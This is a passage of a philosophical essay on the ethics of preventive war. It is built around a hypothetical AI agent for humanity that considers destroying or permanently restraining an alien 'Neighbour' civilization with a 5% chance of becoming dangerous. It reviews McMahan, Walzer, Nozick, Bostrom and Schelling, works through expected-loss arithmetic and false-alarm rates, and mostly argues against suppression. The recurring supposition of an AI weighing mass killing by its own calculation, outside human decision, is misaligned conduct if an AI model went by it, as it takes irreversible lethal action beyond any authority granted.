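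The husband's offence makes him liable only if it could justify some defensive force by itself and makes him responsible for the increased risk. If he had only cheated on his taxes, he would not be liable. McMahan applies this to Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but if it had, it would have been violating the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War of 1991. That violation alone would not have justified a war, but together with the later threat it might have.

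A treaty could therefore change the Neighbour's moral position. At present, the Neighbour breaks no rule by growing stronger. If it had promised not to build certain weapons and then secretly built them, those responsible would have committed the kind of offence that can make someone liable to attack. Breaking an agreed limit would also matter on Walzer's account, so the agent has another reason to try negotiating first.

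The Paralysis case is of the second kind, in which a plan is already under way. Criminal law often treats such preparations as crimes in themselves, as with conspiracy. McMahan's closest real example is the Osirak raid, which destroyed a building and was timed to avoid killing anyone.

The third kind involves only an intention. Suppose your enemy has made no plans but has decided to kill you once you are paralysed. He tells you this because he wants you to know who has beaten you. McMahan thinks you may still kill him if nothing else will save you, and that what he told you matters only as evidence of his intention. By forming that intention, the enemy has greatly increased the chance that you will die unjustly. He has forced you either to kill him or to remain in danger, so the harm should fall on him.

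This reasoning resembles a principle in *Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990) by Farrell, whose work on punishment influenced McMahan. The principle is that if someone knowingly and wrongfully forces another person to choose between harming him and suffering harm, justice allows the other person to harm him, at least if the two harms are roughly proportional.

The step from a plan to a bare intention is the most doubtful part of the argument. The law does not make people criminally liable for intentions alone. Catholic moral theory treats some intentions as wrong in themselves, but McMahan knows of no Catholic writer who thought an intention could make someone a legitimate target. In his example the enemy has also announced what he will do, which is hard to ignore when judging the case. Someone who has only privately resolved to kill, and may still change his mind, has a stronger claim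 not to be attacked.

None of the three kinds covers the Neighbour as first described. It also has not knowingly forced a choice on anyone, since it does not know humanity exists.

### Leaders who plan and soldiers who do not know

McMahan concludes that a preventive war could be just in principle but hardly ever would be in practice, partly because intentions are private and evidence of them is hard to get. He remarks that the morality of prevention would look very different if we had an infallible "intentionometer". A state's intentions are harder to judge than a person's, because many officials with conflicting aims shape what it does, and forecasts of what states will do are often wrong. An agent that could inspect the workings of an artificial mind might come closer to knowing its intentions, but it could not inspect a distant civilization in this way.

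The other difficulty would remain even if the evidence were perfect. In the Unmobilized Military, an example from McMahan's reply to Doyle, a country's leaders are preparing to start an unjust war in a year. Its soldiers are training at their bases and know nothing about the plan. The leaders may be liable, but killing them would not prevent the war, because their unidentified successors would take the killings as proof of aggression and attack in apparent self-defence. The only way to prevent the war is to attack the soldiers.

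McMahan considers several reasons for thinking the soldiers liable. One is that wars are fought between states and the leaders' conduct makes the whole state liable. But then people would be liable for belonging to a state they never chose to join, and civilians would be legitimate targets too. Wearing a uniform doesn't make a soldier liable either, since it would be murder for an American soldier to walk onto a Swedish base today and kill a soldier there.

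McMahan thinks that if being disposed to obey made the soldiers liable, nearly everyone would be liable. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, most people proved willing to hurt others unjustly when someone in authority told them to. McMahan argues in *The Ethics of Killing in War* that readiness to fight back if attacked would also make too many people liable, because many civilians are equally ready to resist an invader. The fact that the soldiers will attack later is not enough either, because in a long war against a country with universal conscription, the same is true of pupils in their last years of school.

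McMahan himself proposes that soldiers are liable to attack if they chose to join the army, or at least chose not to resist conscription, and their leaders are preparing to send them into an unjust war. By joining, they committed themselves to obey, so they share responsibility for a threat they know nothing about. McMahan admits that this makes them liable without any fault, since they may have joined for admirable reasons and been unlucky in their leaders.

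Even under this test, some soldiers are not liable. Some joined at gunpoint, some would refuse to fight an unjust war, and others will have left the army before one starts. An attacker usually can't tell which soldiers these are. Liability also comes in degrees. Soldiers who joined the army of an aggressive dictatorship could expect unjust orders, so they are more liable than the soldiers of a peaceful democracy, and a less grave threat could justify attacking them. A preventive war would therefore mean intentionally killing many people who are barely liable and some who are not liable at all.

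The proposal is in some tension with the second premise. That premise is attractive because it means people can avoid becoming targets by behaving well, and these soldiers have behaved well. If a blameless choice and bad luck are enough to make someone liable, liability depends on conduct only in a much weaker sense. This is a reason to doubt that the soldiers are liable, and it makes the case against preventive war stronger than McMahan's test alone suggests.

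### Whether liability begins later

McMahan allows liability to begin with a decision in someone's mind, but the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan requires much more. Her paper *Defending Imminence* (2004) compares the American case for invading Iraq with the legal defence of battered women who kill their abusers in their sleep. Both rest on the claim that harm was inevitable and that waiting would have made defence impossible. Many scholars have concluded that the only legal test should be whether force was necessary, and that imminence is just a rough sign of necessity.

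Ferzan rejects this conclusion. She understands self-defence as a limited right to respond to aggression, not a right to do whatever survival requires. In her view, imminence plays the role in self-defence that a guilty act plays in the definition of a crime. Until an attack is imminent, there is only a potential threat and no aggression to respond to. Courts have not always required imminence. In an 1870 Kentucky case, the court suggested that a man in continual danger might kill his enemy whenever he got the chance.

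On this account, killing the enemy in the Paralysis case would not be self-defence, because it would not be a response to aggression. One might still justify it on some other ground, or excuse it as the law excuses people who act under duress. This conclusion is hard to accept when the enemy has written out his plan and is waiting for his victim to become helpless. In later work on preventive detention, Ferzan allows the state to restrain dangerous people who have begun to act on a criminal purpose, which brings her closer to McMahan. But losing the right not to be restrained is much less than losing the right not to be killed, and the Neighbour has no criminal purpose to act on.

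Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, asked in 1974 why a country may not attack another that is merely getting stronger. His answer was that the stronger country will do harm only if it later makes a wrong decision. He did not think the reason was that the danger is too uncertain. Suppose neutral experts give a growing country a 5% chance of attacking its neighbour within ten years. Now suppose instead that the country has built a device with a 5% chance of conquering the neighbour, and has started the countdown. The odds are equal, but Nozick thought the neighbour may strike first only in the case of the device, because the harm could then occur without any further decision by the country.

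The agent estimates a 5% chance that the Neighbour, a civilization, will become able and willing to destroy humanity. On Nozick's view, the agent could not attack the Neighbour to prevent this, though it could attack to stop a machine with a 5% chance of destroying humanity.

Nozick considered stricter and looser versions of this principle. The strictest would let others intervene only when the last wrong decision was about to become irreversible. The loosest would let them intervene against any wrong decision and any action based on it. It would let you stop the enemy in the Paralysis case, because he has already made his decision. But even the loosest protects those who are gaining strength for good reasons, such as self-defence.

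A natural objection is that a victim who waits until the other party decides to do wrong may by then be too weak to resist. This shift in power is central to the bargaining theory of war. Nozick recognized the problem but held that others may not interfere if the early stages are harmless and involve no commitment to later wrongdoing, even though holding back will weaken them.

He did not develop a theory of why a future decision should matter so much. McMahan's reply to Doyle suggests one reason. People can keep deliberating and change their minds, and attacking them early fails to respect that capacity. McMahan treats this reason as limited, because effective defence can't wait until the last moment an attacker might relent. The reason is strongest for the Neighbour, which has not even begun to deliberate about attacking humanity.

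### Changing the Neighbour case one fact at a time

The table shows whom the agent could attack or restrain without relying on a lesser-evil justification. Nozick's principle is about which activities one may stop, so his column describes what the agent could do rather than who is liable.

| Fact changed | McMahan | Nozick | Walzer and Ferzan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody |
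| A hostile plan exists | Those who adopted it or knowingly work on it | Stop the plan | Nobody until the danger is much closer |
| Only the leaders know of the plan | The leaders, and perhaps some soldiers | Stop the leaders' plan | Nobody until the danger is much closer |
| All are copies with one shared disposition | Nobody, unless each also keeps a hostile intention | Nothing | Nobody |
| Hostility is built in and not chosen | Nobody | Perhaps restrain them, with compensation | Nobody |

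Suppose the Neighbour decides to destroy humanity, or every civilization it meets, once it is strong enough. The agent should then raise its estimate above 5%. If the agent had good reason not to, perhaps because the plan would probably collapse, the planners would be responsible for a threat, but killing them might still be disproportionate. Walzer would also require active preparation and a danger that grows sharply with waiting, while Ferzan would require an imminent attack.

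A plan does not make a whole population liable. If a million officials, scientists and officers are knowingly working on it, they are one in ten thousand of the Neighbour's people. If the Neighbour's people had voted on the plan, those who supported it might share some responsibility because they helped bring it about, but opponents and small children would still be innocent.

If only the leaders know, and there are 10,000 of them, destroying the Neighbour would kill about a million innocent persons for every guilty leader. Some soldiers might meet McMahan's two conditions, but only if they will still be serving when the attack comes. If the attack is a century away and they live about as long as humans do, none of today's soldiers will be serving then, so none of them is liable. The leaders' guilt could justify attacking them or the equipment they need, but not disabling the industry that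 keeps everyone else alive.

The next change fits the artificial minds best. Suppose all ten billion are copies of a single mind and share a disposition to seize power whenever they think they can succeed. This makes it much easier to predict what the population will do, because testing one copy reveals a great deal about the others. But it does not make the copies liable. McMahan rejects liability based on disposition, and he writes that "liability is not a matter of identity but of choice and action." A copy did not choose its origin, just as people do not choose their ethnic group.

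Copies that share an intention may be an exception. McMahan says that keeping an intention is a mental act, just as forming one is. Suppose the original mind had decided to attack humans before anyone copied it, and that each copy could reconsider the decision but kept it. All ten billion could then be liable at once, a result that no other change considered here produces. This conclusion requires a bare intention to be enough for liability, which is the weakest of McMahan's three grounds. It also requires each copy to have had a real chance to reconsider. A copy that has only just started running has inherited its intention in much the way the boy inherited his genes.

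Finally, suppose that evolution or a designer gave every member of the Neighbour a powerful drive to destroy rivals. This is the Future Killer case with ten billion children. None of them would be liable on McMahan's account, even if the agent's estimate were 99% rather than 5%. If they can resist the drive, those who later decide to attack will become liable at that point. If they cannot resist it, they may never be responsible for what they do, and so may never be liable.

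Nozick's principle has a different implication here. It protects people because they have not yet decided to do wrong, so it does not protect beings that can't decide against it. Such beings resemble the device whose countdown has started, and Nozick thought preventive restraint might be legitimate in such cases. But those who impose the restraint would have to compensate for the disadvantages it causes. For dangerous people confined in advance, he imagined a guarded area with resort hotels, pleasant enough that others would try to get in. If the agent held ten billion persons below a technological ceiling, humanity would owe them enormous compensation. McMahan would require compensation for the boy as well. On neither account could the agent claim that the beings it restrained had brought the restraint on themselves.

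## Whether humanity's survival can outweigh the wrong of attacking the innocent

If the Neighbour's members are innocent, the agent can justify attacking them only as a lesser evil. It would have to admit that the attack wrongs ten billion persons and argue that humanity's safety permits it anyway. Philosophers who accept such arguments set demanding conditions on them. Whether the agent could meet those conditions depends largely on how likely the Neighbour is to become dangerous and how much harm suppression would do.

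### What quarantine can justify

McMahan uses quarantine to distinguish two defences of confining a dangerous person. One is that the person has done something to become liable to confinement. The other is that innocent people urgently need protection. Only the second applies to a traveller quarantined with a deadly infection, who is not accused of anything, or to the boy in the Future Killer case. McMahan regards this second defence as an appeal to utility rather than justice.

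Because the boy keeps all his rights, society must use the mildest means that will protect people. McMahan thinks society may not kill him if it can confine him, even if killing him would protect his victims more surely. If nothing short of killing would work, killing might be proportionate. The same reasoning rules out destroying the Neighbour whenever restraint would remove enough of the danger.

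The agent would owe the Neighbour compensation, just as society would owe the boy. If the agent imposed a technological ceiling, humanity could supply the cures and comforts that the ceiling kept the Neighbour from inventing, as long as these did not make the Neighbour more dangerous. The agent can use this debt to check its reasoning, because a restraint is probably not worth imposing if humanity would not want it once it had to compensate the Neighbour in full. If the agent destroyed the Neighbour (option 1), humanity could never settle the debt, because the dead cannot be compensated.

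The comparison with quarantine makes suppression seem easier to justify than it is. An infection can spread without anyone deciding to spread it, whereas the Neighbour would have to choose to attack. The Neighbour is also far less likely to become dangerous (5%) than the boy is to become a killer (more than 99%). If the danger is more than a century away and the Neighbour's people have human lifespans, almost nobody the agent killed now would have lived to take part in an attack.

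In *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, McMahan describes a constraint that permits killing an innocent person only to prevent a vastly worse outcome. He thinks preventive war could be justified only if not fighting would be disastrous even from an impartial point of view, and that little evidence short of actual aggression could make future aggression probable enough. The number of innocent victims also counts against an attack in a way that the number of guilty people killed does not. For example, someone may kill five would-be murderers, but not five bystanders, to save one life.

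### Supreme emergency

Walzer defends an exception to the ban on killing innocent people in war. Late in 1940, Britain began bombing the centres of German cities. Its bombers could operate effectively only at night, when they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a large city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. The campaign eventually killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer thinks the original decision was defensible because a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably terrible and seemed close, and Britain had no other way to strike at Germany.

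Walzer calls such a situation a supreme emergency. The danger must be both extraordinary and imminent. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were also fighting Germany, so Britain had other ways to win and the exception no longer applied. Most of the civilians killed in the bombing died after that. Walzer believes that even during the emergency, leaders who order such attacks commit a crime and must accept the guilt for it.

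The danger in the Neighbour case is grave enough for Walzer's exception, since nothing worse could happen to humanity than extinction. It doesn't matter that only humanity is at risk, because Walzer would let a single threatened nation invoke the exception, though he hesitates over this. But the danger is not imminent, and the agent has not tried anything else. The agent could reply that it must act early because the Neighbour will later be too strong to stop.

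Walzer's account of Norway shows what can go wrong with early appeals to necessity. In 1939 Winston Churchill argued that a supreme emergency justified mining the coastal waters of neutral Norway to cut off Germany's iron ore supply. Britain laid the mines in April 1940. Germany, which had known of the plans for months, invaded Norway the next day, and its ore supply was safe for the rest of the war. Walzer thinks there was no emergency when Britain made its decision.

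Other philosophers would change or reject the exception. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, notes that some just war theorists treat the protection of civilians as absolute. Neu, in *The supreme emergency of war*, objects that Walzer applies the idea of supreme emergency only to intentional killing. Neu argues that people who have moral reasons to act in ways they know will kill innocents already face a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the deaths. This matters for option 2 because an agent that disabled the Neighbour's industry could say it was aiming only at factories, but it would know that a vast number of persons would die without them.

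*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether one's enemies could also appeal to the supreme emergency exception. If they could, it would help the Neighbour more than humanity, because the agent's attack would put the Neighbour in extreme and immediate danger, while humanity had faced only a distant one.

### Bostrom's case for early force

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends early force on grounds closer to the agent's own. He imagines that a laboratory has built a machine that can assemble objects atom by atom. Dangerous self-replicating devices will soon be much easier to make than defences against them, and other laboratories are about to catch up. Sooner or later someone would release a device that destroyed the biosphere. Bostrom thinks countries should agree to restrict the technology until defences exist. If a country refuses and all persuasion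 fails, he thinks the others should use force, even if that country has not attacked anyone.

Bostrom argues that preventing the destruction of humankind overrides national sovereignty. He also argues that going ahead without enough regulation counts as aggression, since it would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. This second argument concerns liability, at least for the country's leaders. He accepts that many of the country's people would bear little or no responsibility, so he limits the force to what is needed and suggests that compensation may be appropriate.

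Bostrom's example assumes that doing nothing would probably lead to catastrophe and that the country has refused a request to stop. Neither is true of the Neighbour. The restriction he wants would also be temporary, while option 3 is permanent.

In the same article, Bostrom proposes that people acting out of concern for humankind as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximize the chance of avoiding existential disaster. He does not treat this rule as absolute, since there are other moral aims. An agent that did would destroy the Neighbour even if that lowered humanity's risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point. To avoid this result, the agent has to weigh the harm to the Neighbour against the reduction in risk.

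### The count for the Neighbour

Legal scholars have used models of costs and benefits to argue about early force between states. Posner and Sykes (2005), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, model the decision to attack a "rogue" state and argue that the law of self-defence should sometimes permit force before a threat is imminent. For the Neighbour, a simple comparison of expected losses is enough to show what matters. Suppression passes the comparison only if

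w × s × p × H > h × R

Here H and R are the populations of humanity and the rival, p is the chance of the threat, and s is the chance that suppression works. The harm to each member of the rival, as a fraction of a death, is h. The weight on human lives relative to the rival's is w, so w = 1 treats members of both populations alike. Whether a higher weight is justified is a separate question. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that such weights would permit people to do harm as well as to withhold help.

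The chance of the threat is 0.05, and humanity and the Neighbour each number ten billion. If suppression is certain to work, destroying the Neighbour would kill ten billion persons to save an expected 500 million humans. It passes only when w is above 20, which means the agent values one human life more than 20 of theirs. A restraint that harmed each member of the Neighbour 2% as much as death would do as much harm as 200 million deaths, so it passes without any extra weight on humans.

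| Measure | s | h | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction, certain to work | 1 | 1 | above 20 |
| Destruction, removing 60% of the danger | 0.6 | 1 | above 33 |
| Disabling industry, killing 30% | 1 | 0.3 | above 6 |
| Restraint costing 2% of a death each | 1 | 0.02 | above 0.4 |
| The same restraint, with an even chance of working | 0.5 | 0.02 | above 0.8 |

The second row includes the danger of the attack itself. If attacking carried a 2% risk that humanity would be destroyed in the fighting or in later revenge, it would lower the total risk only from 5% to 2%, a 60% reduction.

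Even these figures are biased towards suppression, because they assume that the Neighbour would attack if it became able and willing to. If only half of such civilizations ever attacked, every weight in the table would at least double. A lasting restraint also burdens people not yet born. If three generations of ten billion people each lived under it, the harm would equal 600 million deaths, and the restraint would no longer pass at w = 1.

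The count has disturbing results when the rival is small. At w = 1, it would permit destroying an innocent civilization of 400 million persons, because the expected human loss is 500 million. For a similar reason, Walzer doubts that arithmetic can explain the supreme emergency exception. If it did, large nations would be entitled to do things to save themselves that small nations would not.

### Counting future generations

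The count so far leaves out almost everyone not yet born. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential risk prevention as global priority*, points out that on many theories of value even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Suppose humanity would otherwise have 1,000 future people for every person alive now, or ten trillion in all. A 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 500 billion lives, which is 50 times the Neighbour's present population, so destruction now seems to pass easily.

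But this sum leaves out the Neighbour's own future. If that future is as large as humanity's, destroying the Neighbour eliminates ten trillion future lives for certain, and destruction again requires a weight above 20. If the agent does nothing, there is at least a 95% chance that both civilizations have a future, and otherwise one does. Doing nothing therefore leaves an average of at least 1.95 futures, while a successful attack leaves one. Even if the Neighbour were certain to destroy humanity, one future would remain either way, so an impartial count would be tied.

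Future generations matter more in judging restraints. A temporary restraint that burdened only people alive today but secured humanity's whole future would pass by a huge margin. But a permanent ceiling might keep the Neighbour from settling other planets and eventually having 1,000 times as many people. Nearly all of those people would then never exist, and the loss would be almost as great as if the agent had destroyed the Neighbour. Philosophers disagree about whether such a loss harms anyone, but the agent cannot consistently count it for humanity and ignore it for the Neighbour.

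### Tiny chances of vast harm

An agent that counted only human futures would also have to act on very small probabilities. With ten trillion future people at stake, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is an expected loss of ten billion lives, so any higher chance would justify killing everyone in the Neighbour. If humanity's future were a million times larger, a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough. The agent could hardly rule out a risk that small from any civilization, so it would have to destroy every one it found.

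When both futures count and are about equal in size, a tiny chance of losing one can't outweigh the certain loss of the other. But the problem remains for mild restraints, and for cases where the agent expects humanity's future to be far larger than the rival's. In those cases, the agent's evidence is too poor to base a decision on. A harmless neighbour might one day save humanity from a third civilization, or an attack might provoke a stronger civilization that was watching. The agent has no good way to tell whether these chances are larger or smaller than the one-in-a-billion danger it wants to remove.

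It could instead ignore all chances below some threshold. But any threshold looks arbitrary, and someone who faced many separate dangers, each just below it, would ignore a large total risk. Neither reply gives the agent a reason to disregard the Neighbour, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is not tiny, and people take precautions against much smaller risks.

### Why passing the count is not enough

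A restraint could be impermissible even if it prevents more expected harm than it does. The restraint in the table prevents an expected loss 2.5 times as great as the harm it does. A lesser-evil justification for killing requires the averted outcome to be vastly worse, and although nobody has fixed a number, 2.5 seems too low. If the benefit had to be ten times the harm, the restraint could do each member of the Neighbour no more than 0.5% of the harm of death. A milder standard may be appropriate when nobody dies, but the benefit would still have to exceed the harm.

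The count also ignores how the harm is distributed. Suppose a restraint makes ten billion lives slightly worse, with an average harm per person of 2% of a death. A massacre of 200 million persons that left everyone else unharmed would have the same total, and if it removed the same danger, it too would pass at w = 1. Most people who would accept the restraint would reject the massacre. Walzer denies that deliberately killing innocent people can be right merely because it saves other lives, and he applies this to the later bombing of Germany, which its defenders said would shorten the war.

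After it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, President George W. Bush argued that the world was safer with Saddam Hussein in a prison cell. McMahan replies that the world would be safer if many people were in prison, but that this does not justify imprisoning them.

A restraint whose expected benefits outweigh its harms may still be unnecessary. Suppose that trade, treaties and better defences together would lower the risk from 5% to 1%. The restraint could then prevent an expected loss of only 100 million lives, which at w = 1 would no longer outweigh the 200 million deaths it would cause. A proper assessment therefore has to estimate the danger that would remain after the peaceful measures had been tried.

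### False alarms

The agent would probably meet more than one civilization over the centuries, so it would need a way to tell the dangerous ones from the rest. Suppose it meets 1,000, 5% of them dangerous, and its test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

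About two thirds of the civilizations the test flags are harmless, because harmless civilizations are much more common than dangerous ones. An agent that destroyed every flagged civilization would wipe out 95 harmless ones to stop 45 dangerous ones, and would miss five other dangerous ones.

A flagged civilization has a 32% chance of being dangerous, so the test lowers the weight required for destroying it from 20 to just above 3. If a second test of the same quality also flagged it, the chance would rise to 81%, but only if the two tests' mistakes were independent, which they probably would not be. An agent that misread an unfamiliar civilization's rituals as preparations for war would probably misread its speeches too. For 95% of flagged civilizations to be dangerous after a single test, the test could give a false alarm for only about one harmless civilization in 400.

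An agent can measure its false-alarm rate only if it has observed what became of many similar civilizations, and humanity has observed only its own. An agent that destroys every civilization it flags as a threat will also never learn which ones would have been harmless.

Dipert thinks a preventive attack is permissible if the danger threatens the nation's existence, the adversary will eventually attack, its attack would be unjust, and waiting would seriously increase the risk. Decision-makers must also have strong, objective grounds for believing each of these. The Neighbour case fails the second condition, because an attack will probably never come. The test is also harder to meet because all four conditions must hold. If each were 90% likely and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%.

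Dipert also distinguishes a morally right decision from a morally right action. Leaders who attack on excellent evidence may decide rightly and still do wrong if the threat turns out not to exist. He expects that better technology for gathering information will make justified preventive wars more common. That may be true where someone is hiding relevant facts that already exist. Better surveillance would help much less with the Neighbour, which has not yet formed any intention towards humanity.

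### What happened after real preventive attacks

Governments have sometimes acted on forecasts like the agent's. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and it had unusually specific reasons to fear the reactor. According to McMahan, Iraq had so much oil that it hardly needed nuclear electricity, and an official Baghdad newspaper had written that Iraq intended to use the reactor against "the Zionist enemy", not Iran. Ten years later, Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities during the Gulf War, although Israel was not taking part. McMahan thinks this confirmed that Israel's fear had been rational.

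The raid's effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is less clear. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Iraq to start a new, secret weapons programme, but forced it to use a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The raid destroyed the reactor but strengthened the motive to build a weapon, so s in the count was well below 1.

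In its 2002 security strategy, the United States government argued that a greater threat makes inaction riskier, and so strengthens the case for early action even under uncertainty. This reasoning multiplies harm by probability, as the count does. But in 2003 the government greatly overestimated the probability that Iraq was a threat, and McMahan thinks there was not even a good reason to suppose that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

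In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium when the attacks began. If enriched further, this could be enough for as many as 11 weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). The strikes damaged much of the programme but may not have damaged the stockpile, most of which is probably underground at Isfahan.

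The inspectors can no longer say how much uranium Iran has or where it is. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that in the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, they inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The United States and three European governments urged Iran to let inspectors back into the damaged sites. The day before, Iran had argued that information from inspections could reach the United States and help it plan further attacks. The strikes have therefore made it harder to judge how dangerous Iran is.

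A longer war began in early 2026. According to Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), American officials had warned President Donald Trump that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, attack American forces and survive an attempt at regime change. Six months into the war, PBS News' *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (2026) reported no clear way out.

Diplomacy has not settled the nuclear question either. Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a June memorandum between the two governments that required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and waived some sanctions without permanently ending them. The agreement soon collapsed, and on July 8 Trump said the ceasefire was over. By November Iran was considering new proposals while Trump threatened more strikes. The talks had stalled again over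 the uranium by November 21, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026).

It is too early to say whether the 2025 strikes made Israel and the United States safer. Without them, Iran might have a nuclear weapon by now, or it might still be admitting inspectors. It is also unclear how much the strikes contributed to the 2026 war, which had other causes.

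These cases may also be unrepresentative. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, 2010) examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons. Its statistical analysis found that states were more likely to do so when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when the target was highly autocratic. Unlike the usual target, the Neighbour has no history of conflict with humanity. The study helps explain when states consider an attack, but it can't supply a false-alarm rate, because nobody can observe what a country would have done if no one had attacked it.

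The record should still make the agent less confident in its 5% estimate. American intelligence agencies were wrong about weapons that Iraq supposedly had at the time, even though they were studying a human government that their country had already fought. The agent has the harder task of forecasting the intentions of an unfamiliar civilization up to 200 years ahead. An advanced AI might make better forecasts than a government and face less political pressure to find a threat. It might also be able to inspect artificial minds on Earth more closely than anyone could inspect Iraq. But its estimates would need a record of success before anyone could rely on them to justify an attack.

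The effects of past attacks are most relevant to options 2 to 4, which leave the rival alive with a new grievance and a reason to hide. They are less relevant to option 1, because no state in these cases tried to destroy its rival's entire population. A completely destroyed Neighbour could not rebuild in secret as Iraq did, but humanity might never find out whether it had been dangerous. The Americans who occupied Iraq could at least search for the weapons and discover that they were not there.

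## What follows if every civilization may act preventively

A permission to suppress the Neighbour would rest on facts such as its growth, the estimated danger and the lack of better options. The same facts could hold between two other civilizations, or between humanity and a civilization that sees humanity as the danger. Under the principle philosophers call universalizability, anyone who claims that an act is permissible must accept it from others when the relevant facts are the same. The agent therefore has to ask what would happen if everyone used the permission, and whether humans could accept it if they were the targets.

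### How fear of attack feeds on itself

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. The householder may reason the same way, so each may shoot in self-defence because he fears that the other will.

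Further rounds of mutual suspicion need not make an attack more likely, as Schelling showed with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a war that both start at once 0. Both sides prefer peace, but each has a known chance, say 20%, of attacking anyway through malice, madness or accident. A side that waits can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, while a side that attacks can expect 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both therefore wait, and because each can work out that the other will wait, thinking about the other's suspicions gives neither a further reason to attack.

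At 80%, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. With these payoffs, the limit is 50%. If only one side is over it, the other will attack in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. In this game, fear makes no difference until it passes the limit, and then war is certain.

More generally, waiting is better as long as the odds of an attack are lower than the loss from striking a harmless Neighbour divided by the loss from waiting when the Neighbour is going to attack. A 5% risk means odds of 1 to 19. If the agent treats its estimate as the chance of an attack, it should strike only if waiting by mistake would be more than 19 times as bad as striking by mistake. An agent that gave no weight to the Neighbour's lives might easily conclude that it would be. Anyone who knew that the agent reasoned this way would have good reason to fear it.

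Risks build up gradually when fear makes people nervous, and also when calculating sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss an attack or mistake a seagull for an enemy plane. Making it more sensitive reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. A side that fears attack will therefore accept a higher risk of attacking by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to do the same. Both end up in more danger than if they had agreed on less sensitive systems. Schelling finds that two sides that are equally unlikely to attack on purpose, and that value peace more than victory, would do better with no warning systems than with any identical pair.

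As a remedy, he proposes that a side make its own surprise attacks harder or pay to improve the other's defences. He compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, humanity might become safer by making a rival harder to surprise rather than by suppressing it.

### Why a general permission is dangerous

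Publicly permitting preventive attacks raises the basic risk in this game, because each side then knows that the other may attack without malice or error. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, contrasts two worlds. In one, states generally accept that nobody may attack first. Some still attack first, but rarely enough that waiting is usually safe. A side that can safely wait will probably not attack, which makes waiting safe for the other side too.

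In the second world, states may attack anyone who might attack them. Each has reason to fear the others and knows that their fear gives them a reason to attack, so striking first becomes the reasonable choice. A rule against first attacks removes one common motive for war, the fear that an enemy will strike anyone who waits, though Shue admits that it does not remove hatred or greed. According to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, one legal reason for allowing self-defence only after an armed attack is that states might otherwise pre-empt each other's pre-emptive acts.

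In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) judges rules by what would happen if most states followed them most of the time. He adds that if every state always obeyed, the right rule would probably be pacifism. He considers a general doctrine under which a state may go to war whenever fighting now is better than waiting until an attack is imminent. During the Cold War, this doctrine would have let either superpower strike the other if it saw a good opportunity. In 2002, even Henry Kissinger warned against making prevention a universal principle that would have given India and Pakistan the right to attack each other.

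The doctrine would permit many more wars, and Luban thinks they would rest on judgements of the least reliable kind. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and people rarely assess them rationally when the stakes are high. Even the leaders of a threatening state may not know what they will want in a few years. The doctrine would also make rivals legitimate targets for each other, since any state that is permitted to attack on its own estimate of risk is a potential threat to its rivals. These problems would arise even if every government were honest, and some governments would exaggerate threats to justify wars they wanted for other reasons.

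Even if humanity's agent judged threats better than governments do, that would be no reason to favor letting every civilization act preventively, because the permission would also cover civilizations with much worse judgement.

### Enemies who will attack regardless

Luban accepts a restricted doctrine that allows preventive war against rogue states. By this he means states that are militaristic, have an ideology that approves of violence and a record of acting on it, and are building up the capacity to threaten others. His model is Germany in the mid-1930s, when Hitler had already preached aggression for years and was rearming. Luban considers an attack by such a state likely enough to count as imminent, even if it is not close in time. He mentions 80% as a possible threshold for that likelihood.

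He adds several conditions to keep the doctrine narrow. Only the likely victim may attack, so Iran or Israel might have had grounds for war against an Iraq that was developing nuclear weapons, but the United States would not have. The threat must be an armed attack that would violate people's basic rights. If a threat to prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified bombing Pearl Harbor, because it depended on imported raw materials and the American navy could have cut them off.

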